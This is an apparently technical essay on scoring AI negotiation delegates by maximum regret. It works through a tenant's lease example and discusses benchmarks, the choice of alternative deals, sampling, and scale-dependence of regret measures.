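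Zilberstein and colleagues averaged everyone's weights and trained a program to allocate hearts accordingly. In a simulation based on records from 2019, it achieved 95% of the utility of a perfect allocation made with hindsight, compared with 66% for the existing American policy. But a simple policy that always gave the heart to the patient with the most years to gain reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the exact weights.

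Averaging the weights also hides disagreement among participants. The mean weight on transplants for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons was 0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.16, so some participants must have cared about it far more than others. A policy can be nearly perfect for the average weights and still disappoint those people. Its maximum regret over the 26 sets of weights would measure how badly it could disappoint any participant.

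In simulations, the two-phase method also needed fewer questions to recover the weights accurately than a method based on minimax regret, though minimax regret is designed to find a good option rather than accurate weights.

The effort may be worthwhile for a company that will negotiate hundreds of similar contracts. But even after forty questions, a quarter of the predictions were wrong, so trying to learn the utility function first greatly narrows the range of functions the principal might have and still leaves more than one.

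### When the tester fills in what the principal left open

The main objection to writing down a utility function is that the tester decides something the principal didn't. In the tenant's case, that decision can determine the whole result. The table shows Deal 1's score under Microsoft's formula for four sets of weights, assuming the landlord would have accepted any of the four leases. All four sets fit the tenant's two remarks.

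| Weights on rent, flexibility and date | Best lease | Score of Deal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | Deal 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Deal 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Deal 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Deal 1 | 1 |

A tester could thus give the same lease the lowest possible score or the highest without contradicting anything the tenant said.

In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the delegate knows the user's value function, so it doesn't have to guess what the user wants. A delegate that knows the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 should sign Deal 1, and it deserves a low score if it signs anything else. Microsoft argues that controlling both sides' constraints lets it "measure exactly how the available value was divided". That precision made it possible to separate negligent delegates from ineffective ones, and it let Zhang and colleagues trace each agent's losses to their causes. When the instructions are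 vague, a judge can't easily tell whether a delegate bargained badly or misjudged what the tenant wanted.

If price is the only issue, the objection to using a single utility function has little force. Every buyer wants to pay less, and overpaying by $100 costs each of them $100. The maximum regret in dollars is the same as the ordinary regret, so scoring over a set of utility functions would change nothing in TERMS-Bench or Microsoft's marketplace.

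The reply works less well for tests that hide the true utility function from the delegate. A delegate that signs Deal 1 for the tenant may get 0 or 1 depending on weights it could not know. Testers can reduce the role of luck by averaging over many simulated users, but the result is then an expected loss, which depends on how the tester draws the weights. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, for example, draws them from uniform distributions.

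Tests with complete instructions also can't show whether a delegate would notice that the tenant's two remarks don't settle the choice between Deals 2 and 3. Nor can they show whether it would then ask her, compromise on Deal 4, or gamble on Deal 2 or 3.

### Rescoring a test over a set of utilities

A tester could fill this gap by changing only the delegate's instructions and the scoring in an existing test, while keeping the same scenarios, counterparts and possible deals.

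The car-purchase test needs the fewest changes. In some of its negotiations, an agent already receives a summary of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible terms. A tester could give the buyer's delegate the same kind of summary of the buyer's own preferences instead of the exact weights. The utilities consistent with the summary would be those that give every critical term at least as much weight as every important one, and every important term at least as much as every flexible one. The tester could then calculate the maximum regret of the signed contract with the methods described earlier.

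The delegates would have to negotiate again to be scored on maximum regret, because rescoring their old deals would be unfair. Suppose a delegate knew that its tenant cared only about rent and got her the cheapest lease by accepting a twelve-month tie-in. Scoring that lease against tenants who care about flexibility would penalise the delegate for doing what its own tenant wanted.

The calendar tasks need more care because each time slot has its own value. Suppose the slots free on both calendars are 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 4 p.m., worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the user, and the delegate books 1 p.m. Its Outcome Optimality is 0.57 and its regret is 0.3. Now suppose the user had only ranked the slots in that order. Their values could then be any numbers between 0 and 1 that fit the ranking, so 9 a.m. might be worth 1 and the other two 0. Booking 1 p.m. and booking 4 p.m. would both have a maximum regret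 of 1, so the score couldn't distinguish the second-best slot from the worst.

Rough ranges would solve this. If the user says that 9 a.m. is worth at least 0.8, 1 p.m. between 0.5 and 0.7, and 4 p.m. at most 0.3, the maximum regret is 0.5 for 1 p.m. and still 1 for 4 p.m. A real user wouldn't give decimals, so the tester would have to translate words such as "fine" and "only if necessary" into ranges, and publish the translation so that others could dispute it.

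The original value function is still useful. As long as the new instructions are true of it, it is one of the consistent utilities, and the tester can report the user's actual loss next to the maximum. In the calendar example, these are 0.3 and 0.5. The tester could also borrow the method Zhang and colleagues used for opponents by running each delegate twice, once with the vague instructions and once with the full value function. If the second run produces much better deals, the delegate can bargain but needs more information about its principal. If both runs produce equally bad deals, better instructions won't help.

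## Which deals should count as the alternatives

Deal 1's maximum regret is 30 if the landlord would have signed any of the four leases. If he would have refused Deal 2, the score drops to 20, because the best lease left for a tenant who cares only about rent is Deal 4. If the judge counts only deals that came up in the negotiation, and those were Deals 1 and 3, the score is 10. If Deal 1 is the only deal on the list, the score is zero. The lease and the tenant's instructions are the same in all four cases, so the judge needs to justify the list of alternatives in order to justify the score.

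### Longer lists never lower the score

Under any one utility function, a new deal can raise the best utility on the list or leave it alone, but it can't lower it. So no tenant's regret falls when the list grows, and the largest regret can't fall either. If every deal on list A is also on list B, then:

MR(x; A) ≤ MR(x; B)

When the judge adds a single deal n to list A, the new score is the larger of two numbers, the old score and the pairwise regret of x against n:

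MR(x; A plus n) = max of MR(x; A) and R(x, n)

Adding a deal to the list of alternatives usually leaves every score unchanged. A new deal can raise a score only if at least one consistent tenant would strictly prefer it to everything already on the list. Otherwise, every consistent tenant already has a deal on the list that is at least as good for her, so her regret stays the same. For example, if the judge added the lease with scores of 65, 50 and 45, which failed the test of possible optimality, to the other four, their maximum regret would not change.

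Adding a deal to the list of alternatives may leave another deal's score unchanged, even if the added deal is the best one at some weights. Deal 4 is the best of the four leases at the weights (0.7, 0.3, 0), but adding it to a list of the other three leaves Deal 1's score at 30. This is because a tenant who cares only about rent loses more by getting Deal 1 instead of Deal 2 than any tenant loses by getting Deal 1 instead of Deal 4.

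So if a judge and a developer disagree about which deals the landlord would have accepted, they only need to resolve this for the deals that would be some consistent tenant's favourite.

### Five possible lists

A judge could draw up the list in at least five ways.

| Alternatives | What the delegate answers for | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|
| Every conceivable deal | Falling short of the best terms anyone could imagine | The issues and their possible settings |
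| The zone of possible agreement | Not getting terms that the counterpart could have lived with | The counterpart's reservation value |
| Deals this counterpart would have accepted | Not getting terms that better bargaining would have won | How the counterpart responds to offers |
| Offers in the transcript | Passing over an offer that the counterpart made | The transcript |
| No deal | Signing something worse than walking away | What walking away is worth to the principal |

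The deals that the landlord would have accepted normally lie inside the zone, and the zone lies inside the set of conceivable deals. Widening the list can therefore raise the delegate's score but not lower it. It can also change which of two delegates scores higher.

### Deals that the landlord would never sign

Suppose the judge adds Deal 5, a lease the landlord would never sign. It scores 100 for rent, 95 for flexibility and 90 for the date.

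| Lease | Score against the four leases | Score with Deal 5 added |
|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Deal 2 | 15 | 48.3 |
| Deal 3 | 40 | 50 |
| Deal 4 | 10 | 45 |

Deal 4 had the lowest score of the four, and now Deal 1 does. A delegate that signed Deal 1 would now rank above one that signed Deal 4 because of a lease that neither could have got.

The reversal isn't a quirk of these numbers. If every combination of settings counts, the list includes an ideal lease that scores 100 on each issue. The weights add up to 1, so the ideal lease is worth 100 to every tenant, and the formula for maximum regret simplifies:

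MR(x) = max over u in U of [100 − u(x)] = 100 − the lowest utility of x

So a judge who counts every conceivable deal as an alternative in effect scores each lease by its lowest utility. This cautious rule favours Deal 1 and gives no credit for bargaining well in a bad market.

Boutilier and colleagues avoid the problem by separating what a user wants from what she can have. Hard constraints determine which configurations are feasible, and her preferences about the others are not directly relevant to the decision. This works well when a car-rental company publishes its catalogue, but in a negotiation the constraints include the landlord's limits, which he has good reason to hide.

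The list of conceivable deals is still useful for setting an upper limit on the score from any shorter list, because adding deals never lowers the score. A judge who knows nothing about the landlord can therefore say that Deal 1's maximum regret is at most 40.

### The zone of possible agreement and the option of no deal

When testers set both sides' limits themselves, they often count the deals in the zone of possible agreement as the alternatives, as Microsoft does in its calendar and marketplace tasks.

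The tenant's edge of the zone is hard to locate when she has said so little about her preferences, but the judge doesn't need to find it if the list of alternatives includes "no deal". Under any given utility function, a lease that she ought to refuse is worth less to her than no deal, so it can't be her best alternative. The judge therefore only has to find the landlord's limit, list every lease that the landlord would accept, add "no deal", and calculate the score as usual.

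Suppose that if the tenant says no, she stays in her present flat, which costs $1,600 a month but lets her leave at any time and avoids a move on an awkward date. That outcome scores 0 for rent and 100 for each of the other two issues, so it is worth 0 to a tenant who cares only about rent and 66.7 to one who weighs the three issues equally. Adding it to the list of alternatives raises Deal 4's score from 10 to 16.7, because the tenant who weighs the issues equally would have done better by staying. Deal 1's score remains 30.

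A judge also needs to score delegates that sign nothing. Walking away here has a maximum regret of 90, since a tenant who cares only about rent would keep paying $1,600 when she could have paid $1,150. In other negotiations, walking away is the right result. Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement as a possible outcome with a utility of zero for both sides, so an agent that walks away when no price suits both sides has made no mistake.

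The zone sets a demanding standard. To get full marks in Microsoft's marketplace, a buyer must pay the lowest price the seller would take, which sensible sellers try to prevent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), uses a similar standard for a game in which three players trade coloured chips that each privately values differently. A linear programme finds the allocation with the highest total value that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. The researchers point out that players are unlikely to reach this maximum, because no bargaining method can guarantee it when information is private. In their experiments, no type of player averaged more than 80% of it. A judge who uses the zone should therefore expect some regret even from an excellent delegate.

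Some tasks may have no usable zone. Microsoft's examples are drafting a sensitive message and navigating team dynamics, where a good outcome depends on relationships and judgement.

### What this counterpart would have accepted

A fairer list contains only the deals that this landlord would have accepted. To draw it up, a judge has to know both his limit and how he responds to offers.

Testers can know which deals the counterpart would have accepted if they program it themselves. In *E-Commerce Bench*, by Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), an AI agent runs online shops for a simulated year and buys stock from a pool of 576 suppliers. Fixed rules decide every supplier's prices, concessions and acceptances, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. A judge could rerun the rules with different offers to see which ones a supplier would have taken. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026)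 also makes both the counterpart and the principal deterministic.

Zhang and colleagues take the idea further by comparing an agent only with an oracle, the result that the best bargaining policy would have achieved against their programmed opponent. That result can be less than the whole zone.

A deal isn't always available just because the other side accepts it. For example, about a quarter of the suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* are fraudulent. A very low price from one of them isn't an alternative to a fair price from an honest supplier, so a judge should either leave it out or value it by what the buyer would actually receive.

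If the counterpart is a language model that makes its own decisions, it may accept an offer in one run and refuse the same offer in the next. A judge could repeat each offer many times and count a deal as available if the counterpart accepts it in at least a set share of runs. The score then depends on that cut-off. Suppose the landlord accepts Deal 2 in 40% of runs and the other leases in nearly all of them. Deal 1 scores 20 if the cut-off is one half, which excludes Deal 2, and 30 if it is one third, which includes Deal 2.

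### Offers that come too late

The landlord's answer may also depend on the day. He might refuse Deal 4 on Monday and offer it on Tuesday, after the delegate has signed Deal 1.

Qian and colleagues handle timing by looking back over each finished game and comparing a player's move with the opportunities that came later. They sort moves into three groups:

- *No regret*: no later move would have earned the player more.
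- *Forced regret*: a better option came up later, but the player's earlier decisions made it impossible to take.
- *Unforced regret*: the player could have taken a better option and didn't.

In one game, a player traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00. The player's regret at missing this trade was forced, because they had only one red chip left. Later in the same game, a different player incurred an unforced regret by turning down a trade worth ten cents that they had enough chips to accept.

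This analysis found that humans and AI agents played differently despite similar earnings. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62% of the upper bound and groups of humans 59%. But the AI agents often committed their chips early, on terms that favoured the other side, and then couldn't take better trades. Both humans and AI agents also had many unforced regrets. The two AI models date from 2024, and Qian and colleagues classified only moves whose purpose was clear, so the pattern may not hold for newer delegates or for every kind of move.

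A judge has to make the same choice about the tenant's lease. If the landlord would have signed only Deals 1 and 3 on Monday, Deal 1 scores 10 when the judge counts only Monday's deals, and 20 when the judge adds Tuesday's offer of Deal 4. Waiting a day could have gained her as much as 20 points, which is the gain if she cares only about rent. Signing early was not necessarily a mistake, because the delegate may have had no reason to expect a better offer, and another tenant may have been about to take the flat.

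### Offers in the transcript

In a real negotiation, the judge may have only the transcript. The landlord's written offers are good evidence, because a developer can hardly deny that they were available. But if only these offers count as alternatives, the delegate has an incentive not to look for others.

Suppose one delegate finds out that the landlord would sign any of the four leases, and chooses Deal 4. Its score is 10. Another accepts Deal 3 as soon as the landlord proposes it, without asking about anything else. Deal 3 has the highest maximum regret of the four, but the second delegate scores zero because its transcript contains no other offer. Training delegates on this score would teach them to take the first offer.

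The incentive gets worse if the judge also counts offers that the delegate made and the landlord refused. A delegate that first asked for Deal 5 and then settled for Deal 1 would score 40, which it could have avoided by never asking for good terms.

AI agents already tend to take the first offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which AI assistants bought restaurant meals or home improvements for customers from businesses represented by other AI agents. Depending on the model and the market, the assistants chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first proposal, but in the home-improvement market it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

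The researchers compared what each customer gained with what she would have gained from the cheapest business that met all her requirements, whether or not her assistant had contacted it. A customer's gain was the value of a complete order minus the price, and the value was zero if anything she required was missing. If the researchers had counted only the proposals that each assistant received, an assistant that stopped after one proposal would have had a regret score of zero.

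Searching more widely didn't always help, though. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted more as the list grew, got no better results. Although all these models date from 2025 or earlier, the results are a reason not to give delegates points for exploring. If the list of alternative deals doesn't depend on the transcript, delegates get no points for exploring, but they also can't improve their score by failing to find better deals.

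### When the delegate controls what the principal sees

*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) studies a version of this problem in which options can be hidden deliberately. An organisation must choose a project, but one of its departments knows which projects are available and can hide the ones it doesn't like. Guo and Shmaya define the organisation's regret as its payoff from the best available project, including any the department hid, minus the payoff it actually gets.

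In their main example, a pet project is worth 1 to the department and 1/2 to the organisation, while a useful project is worth nothing to the department and 1 to the organisation. If the department may propose only one project and the organisation always approves the pet project, the department will hide the useful one. The organisation then appears to have lost nothing, because it approved the only proposal, but it has lost 1/2. Always rejecting the pet project can also lose the organisation 1/2, because the pet project may be the only one available.

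The organisation can do better if it lets the department propose both projects and promises to choose partly at random:

- If the department proposes only the pet project, the organisation approves it half the time.
- If the department proposes both, the organisation picks each of them half the time.

The department gets 1/2 on average either way, so it gains nothing by hiding the useful project. The organisation gets 1/4 on average instead of 1/2 when only the pet project is available, and 3/4 instead of 1 when both are, so its regret falls to 1/4 in both cases. Guo and Shmaya prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/4 when the two sides' payoffs can each be anything from 0 to 1. They also prove that letting the department propose two projects works as well as letting it propose any number.

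A tenant could borrow part of this idea by telling her delegate to bring back two leases for her to choose between. She would then see at least one alternative that a transcript might have left out. This wouldn't fully solve her problem, because a hasty delegate may never find out what else the landlord would sign. The department in Guo and Shmaya's paper already knows every available project and hides some on purpose.

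A judge who can't test the landlord may do best to report a range. The landlord's offers give a lower limit on the score, and the conceivable deals give an upper limit. If the landlord offered only Deals 1 and 3, Deal 1's maximum regret is between 10 and 40. Evidence about what similar landlords accept could narrow that range.

### Scoring against a sample of deals

A judge who knows exactly what the counterpart would accept may still face millions of possible deals. One shortcut is to calculate regret against a random sample of them. Because the sample is part of the full list, the result can be too low but never too high.

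In the lease example, Deal 1's pairwise regret is 30 against Deal 2, 10 against Deal 3 and 20 against Deal 4. If the judge draws one of these rivals at random, Deal 1's average score is 20. With two rivals the average is 26.7, and the score is certain to be 30 only with all three. A sample that misses Deal 2, the strongest rival, gives too low a score because the other two produce less regret.

Samples from long lists can be much worse, because the strongest rivals may be very rare. If only one deal in 10,000 would raise the score above a certain level, a sample of 1,000 deals misses all of them about 90% of the time. After drawing 1,000 deals, a judge can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the full list would give a higher score than the sample did. But the sample doesn't show how much higher those scores would be.

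Separate samples can also make a worse deal look better. Suppose one delegate signed Deal 1, which scores 30 because the judge happens to compare it with Deal 2. Another signed Deal 3, which scores 10 because the judge compares it with Deal 1. Against the full list, Deal 3 scores 40 and Deal 1 still scores 30, so Deal 3 is worse. Judges should therefore use the same sample for every delegate that bargains with the same counterpart for the same principal. This removes one source of luck, but the ranking can still be wrong. If the shared sample contains only Deal 3, Deal 1 scores 10 and Deal 2 scores 15, although their full scores are 30 and 15.

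Searching for witnesses is better than drawing deals at random. The judge can pick a set of weights that fits the tenant's remarks, find the best available deal for those weights, and repeat this for many sets. Every deal found this way is some consistent tenant's favourite, and only such deals can raise a score. For the four leases, three searches are enough, one at each corner of the triangle. If there are too many corners to check, the result is still only a lower limit, but the search no longer wastes effort on deals that nobody would choose. An integer programme can search the deals and the weights together and also give an upper limit.

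### A shortlist that stands in for the full list

A tester who plans to score many delegates can prepare a shortlist of deals in advance. Database researchers study the similar task of choosing a few items that represent a large database well for every user. In *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017) look for a single small set that works for all possible weights.

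*GRMR* (2020) defines a shortlist as an *ε-regret set* if, for every linear utility function, its best item is worth at least 1 − ε times as much as the best item in the whole database. *Understanding the compromise between skyline and ranking queries* (2022) gives an example with two motorcycles shortlisted from eight. Under the utility functions considered there, the better of the two is never more than 5% worse than the best of all eight.

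This definition limits the error in a delegate's score. If the shortlist's best deal is never more than a fraction ε below the best deal on the full list, then:

MR(x; full list) ≤ MR(x; shortlist) + ε × the highest possible utility

With utilities up to 100 and ε equal to 0.05, a score computed from the shortlist is at most 5 points too low. Deals 2 and 3 would make a good shortlist for the tenant's four leases, because every consistent tenant values at least one of them within 5 points of their favourite.

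*GRMR* proves that finding the smallest possible shortlist is NP-hard when the items have three or more attributes, but a tester doesn't need the smallest. Agarwal and colleagues offer two faster approximate methods with proven guarantees. Because such a shortlist works for all weights, the tester needs to build it only once for each programmed counterpart and can reuse it for principals with quite different instructions.

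Agarwal and colleagues also study a more forgiving measure, which compares the shortlist with the k-th best item in the database. *Comparing modern techniques for querying data starting from top-k and skyline queries* (2022) presents this as a remedy for the ordinary measure's dependence on the single best item. If a judge compares Deal 1 with each tenant's second-best lease, its score falls from 30 to 20.

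This change would protect a delegate if the judge put one impossible deal on the list by mistake. Deal 5 is every tenant's favourite, so each tenant's second-best lease is the best of the original four, and Deals 1 and 4 return to their old scores of 30 and 10. But if the list was right, the delegate would no longer be penalised for missing the best lease, which is what the score was supposed to detect.

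### Should a third deal affect how two others rank?

Adding Deal 5 changed which of Deals 1 and 4 had the lower score. Many decision theorists would object to this even if the landlord had been willing to sign Deal 5, because they think the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Maximum regret violates this requirement, which is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

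Guo and Shmaya cite Milnor (1954) and Stoye (2011) for sets of axioms that justify the minimax regret rule. No such set can include full independence, because the rule violates it. The rule does satisfy a weaker form of independence, since adding a deal that isn't strictly the best for any consistent tenant never changes the other deals' scores or their ranking.

Adding Deal 5 changed how many points each tenant can complain of losing, but not how any tenant compares Deal 1 with Deal 4. With or without it, a tenant who cares only about rent is 20 points better off with Deal 4, and one who weighs all three issues equally is 10 points better off with Deal 1. When only the four leases are available, nobody who gets Deal 4 can complain of losing more than 10 points. If Deal 5 is available too, the tenant who weighs the issues equally can complain of losing 45.

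Defenders of regret say this is how it should be, because regret measures avoidable loss, and what the delegate could have avoided depends on what was available. If the landlord would have signed Deal 5, the complaint of 45 is justified. This reply works only if the list of alternatives is accurate. If Deal 5 was never available, the complaint is unfounded. A judge who uses maximum regret therefore has to take more care over the list than one who ranks deals by expected loss.

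A critic could still object to using Deal 5 to decide between two delegates that both missed it. The judge could instead compare their two leases directly, so that no other lease can affect the result. Deal 4 could be better than Deal 1 by up to 20 points, while Deal 1 could be better than Deal 4 by at most 10, so Deal 4 wins.

Direct comparisons have a flaw of their own, however. Here are three other leases and their values at the corners of the tenant's triangle.

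| Lease (rent, flexibility, date) | Only rent counts | Rent and flexibility count equally | All three count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (60, 60, 60) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Y (63, 53, 58) | 63 | 58 | 58 |
| Z (61, 61, 46) | 61 | 61 | 56 |

Y could be better than X by 3 points and worse by only 2, so Y beats X. Z beats Y by the same margins. But X could be better than Z by 4 points and worse by only 1, so X beats Z. The comparisons form a cycle, so a judge can't use them to rank three delegates.

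A tester can compare two delegates directly, but needs a common list of alternative deals to rank more than two. The tester should publish the list, or the rule that generates it, before the delegates start bargaining, so that nobody can add or remove a deal afterwards to help a favourite.

### A score for one counterpart

A delegate that has an excellent score with one counterpart may still do badly with the next. Zilberstein and colleagues observe that a limit on regret for one set of feasible options does not generally hold for another. This mattered to them because the possible heart-allocation policies change with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice. In the tenant's case, Deal 4 scores 10 with a landlord who would sign any of the four leases, but it would score 45 with a more generous landlord who would also sign Deal 5. A tester who wants to judge a delegate in general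 has to try it with many counterparts and list the possible deals separately for each.

Zilberstein and colleagues show that one special list would avoid the dependence on particular options. It consists of imaginary outcomes like those in the second phase of their questions, whose squared scores add up to 1. If each set of weights is scaled in the same way, a person's favourite outcome has a utility of exactly 1. If the software's estimate of her weights is û, and an outcome with those scores is the one it would choose for her, the maximum regret is:

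MR(û) = max over u in U of [1 − u · û] = ½ × (the largest distance between û and any consistent u)²

Here u · û is the utility of the chosen outcome to a person with weights u. The score now depends only on how precisely the software has estimated what the tenant wants. A tester could use it to measure how much a delegate had learned about her before it started bargaining. It couldn't replace the score for the lease, because the formula doesn't include the landlord or anything he would agree to.

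## On what scale losses under different utilities can be compared

Deal 1's maximum regret is 30 because a tenant who cares only about rent would lose 30 points by getting it. A tenant who cares equally about rent and flexibility would lose 10. By taking the larger figure, the judge assumes that a point is worth the same to both possible tenants, and nothing the real tenant said supports that.

Economists have the same problem when they compare different people's utilities. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can't tell from Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone whether her preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as his preference for beer over vodka. The possible tenants are versions of one person, but their utility functions alone don't tell us how strong their preferences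 are relative to each other either.

The judge implicitly sets the scale for comparing losses by requiring the weights to add up to 1. A lease that scores 100 on every issue is then worth 100 to every possible tenant, and one that scores 0 on every issue is worth 0. Using this scale therefore means assuming that all possible tenants care equally about the difference between the ideal lease and the worst one. That is a convention, and a tenant who is indifferent to flexibility and dates might well care less about which lease they get.

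The judge can't simply drop the rule, because without some limit on the weights every maximum regret would be either zero or infinite.

### Euros and cents

Wilson shows how much the choice of units can matter. A firm is choosing between two versions of a product. Version A scores 20 for reputation and earns €2 per item, while version B scores 44 and earns €1. The firm has said only that it likes A at least as much as a third version, which scores 24 and earns €1. An extra euro of profit per item must therefore be worth at least four points of reputation to the firm.

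If the weights on profit and reputation add up to 1, the firm's weight on reputation can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A firm that cares only about profit loses 1 by choosing B. A firm that gives reputation a weight of 0.2 loses 24 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = 4 by choosing A. The maximum regret is therefore 4 for A and 1 for B, which makes B look much safer.

If the analyst instead records profit in cents, the versions earn 200 and 100, and the weights 0.2 and 0.8 become 25/26 and 1/26, which describe the same trade-off. A's maximum regret is then (24 × 25 − 100)/26, or about 19, and B's is 100. A looks much safer, although neither the products nor the firm's preferences have changed.

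Requiring the weights to add up to 1 causes the reversal. In euros, the two extreme firms put weights of 1 and 0.8 on profit, so a euro counts about equally for both. In cents, the weights are 1 and 1/26, so a cent counts 26 times as much for the firm that cares only about profit, and that firm's loss dominates the score. The two versions tie if the unit of profit is a sixteenth of a euro. In hundredths of a cent, B's maximum regret is 10,000 and A's is still about 20.

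### Rescaling the lease

The same thing can happen to the tenant. Suppose the judge divides the scores on each issue by a factor s and converts her remarks so that they describe the same trade-offs as before. The judge doesn't need to start again, because Wilson proves that the new score comes from the old corners:

new maximum regret of x = max over corners w of [regret of x at w] / [s(rent) × w(rent) + s(flexibility) × w(flexibility) + s(date) × w(date)]

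If rent runs from 0 to 300 instead of 0 to 100, its factor is 1/3 and the others are 1. Deal 4's maximum regret then rises from 10 to 30 and Deal 2's rises from 15 to 22.5, which makes Deal 2 the minimax deal.

Wilson also works out when such a change can grow without limit. For two deals, x and y, rescaling can make x's maximum regret any multiple of y's if there is a corner where y is best and x isn't, and y is also best at every other corner that puts weight only on issues that have weight at the first. If there is no such corner, the ratio has an upper limit.

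Deal 2 is the tenant's best lease at the corner where only rent counts, which is the only corner that gives no weight to flexibility or the date. A judge who stretches the rent scale far enough can therefore make Deals 1, 3 and 4 look a thousand times worse than Deal 2, but no rescaling can make Deal 2 look that much worse than the others.

### Trying a range of scales

Wilson's remedy is to calculate a deal's lowest and highest maximum regret over all scalings that seem reasonable. Multiplying every factor by the same number only divides every score by that number, so he suggests adjusting the factors to add up to the number of issues. One linear programme then finds the deal's lowest score. Finding its highest score takes one small calculation per corner, which finds the scaling that gives the loss there the most weight.

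Suppose the judge thinks the rent scale could reasonably be anything from half to double its present length compared with the others.

| Lease | Original score | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Deal 2 | 15 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Deal 3 | 40 | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| Deal 4 | 10 | 10 | 16.7 |

Deal 1's score of 30 is clearly imprecise, but even its lowest score is above the highest scores of Deals 2 and 4, so a judge can still criticise the delegate for signing it. It is much less clear whether Deal 4 is better than Deal 2, because their ranges overlap.

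No rescaling of this kind gives Deal 1 a lower maximum regret than Deal 4. Deal 1's regret at the corner where only rent counts is 30/s(rent). Deal 4's regrets at the three corners are 10/s(rent), 10/[s(rent) + s(flexibility)] and 30/[s(rent) + s(flexibility) + s(date)], and none of these can be larger than 30/s(rent).

Scaling also matters less as the principal says more about their preferences. Wilson proves that if every weight is known to within 10%, rescaling can change the ratio of two deals' maximum regrets by at most 10%. The tenant's remarks are much less precise than that, and her weight on the date could be anything from zero to a third.

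Another response is to stop measuring losses. Punkka and Salo (2014), in *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models*, show that many common decision rules depend on the scale when preferences are incomplete, though none do when preferences are fully specified. They propose reporting the best and worst rank each option can have under any consistent utility. Units can't affect a rank. But Deals 1, 2 and 3 can each come first or last, and Deal 4 can come first or tie for last, so the ranks provide almost no information about this delegate. Like the test of possible optimality, they don't measure the size of a loss.

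### How one bad flat can move every score

Analysts often set the scale from the data, giving 0 to the worst listed value and 100 to the best. The scores are then the same whether values are in euros or cents, but they depend on which options are listed. Wilson warns that a very poor option, which seems irrelevant, can change the scaling considerably.

Suppose someone adds a flat at $3,600 a month with the longest tie-in and the worst date. No consistent tenant would choose it. But if the judge stretches the rent scale to include it, the scale spans $2,500 instead of $500, and a $100 difference is worth 4 points instead of 20.

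The effect depends on how the judge treats her remark that rent matters at least as much as flexibility. The judge might apply the inequality w(rent) ≥ w(flexibility) unchanged to the new scale, or convert it to preserve her trade-offs between dollars and months.

| Lease | Original score | Flat added, same inequalities | Flat added, same trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| Deal 2 | 15 | 31 | 5.7 |
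| Deal 3 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Deal 4 | 10 | 18 | 4.3 |

Keeping the inequalities turns Deal 3 from the worst lease into the best, but it changes what the judge's comparison means. She originally compared a shorter tie-in with a saving of $500. The same inequality now compares it with a saving of $2,500, which is a much weaker claim about the value of each dollar. If she keeps her trade-offs instead, the deals stay in their original order, although Deals 1 and 2 are now almost level.

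The delegate and judge can avoid both problems if the delegate states the ranges when it asks about importance ("rents from $1,100 to $1,600") and the judge never changes them afterwards. Where no natural range exists, someone still has to choose one. Wilson lists several defensible methods, such as dividing by the standard deviation, leaving out outliers or using historical data, and each requires further choices about which outliers to drop or how far back to go.

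### Dividing by the best utility

Another approach divides each possible tenant's regret by a quantity in her own units, so that the units cancel. The simplest such quantity is the utility of her best alternative. *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* uses this kind of ratio to draw up shortlists, which stay the same whether a car's efficiency is in miles per gallon or kilometres per litre. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber, 2025) scores a decision by the smallest share of the best attainable value that it achieves under any weights. That share is 60/90, or 67%, for Deal 1 and 50/60, or 83%, for Deal 4.

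These ratios need a meaningful zero. If the judge added 100 to every score, no tenant's preferences or regrets would change, but Deal 1's share would rise to 160/190, or 84%. Unlike a firm's profit, a lease's flexibility has no natural zero. The judge set the zero at a twelve-month tie-in only because that was the longest on offer.

### Four scale-free scores

Wilson (2024), in *Scale-Invariant Variations of Max Regret*, divides regret by a range of utility values instead, so that neither the unit nor the zero matters. The score of a deal is the largest value of this ratio over all consistent weights:

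score of x = max over w of [regret of x at w] / D(w)

Doubling the weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the weights no longer need to add up to a fixed total. Wilson's *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties* compares four choices of D. Two of them use imaginary leases. One takes the best score on each issue from anywhere on the list, (90, 90, 60), and the other takes the worst, (50, 20, 20). The last column shows D for a tenant who cares equally about rent and flexibility.

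| Name | Definition of D | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | Utility of the best deal minus the average utility of all the deals | 7.5 |
| Gap | Utility of the best deal minus that of the worst deal | 15 |
| Distance to the imaginary worst | Utility of the best deal minus that of the imaginary worst deal | 35 |
| Full span | Utility of the imaginary best deal minus that of the imaginary worst deal | 55 |

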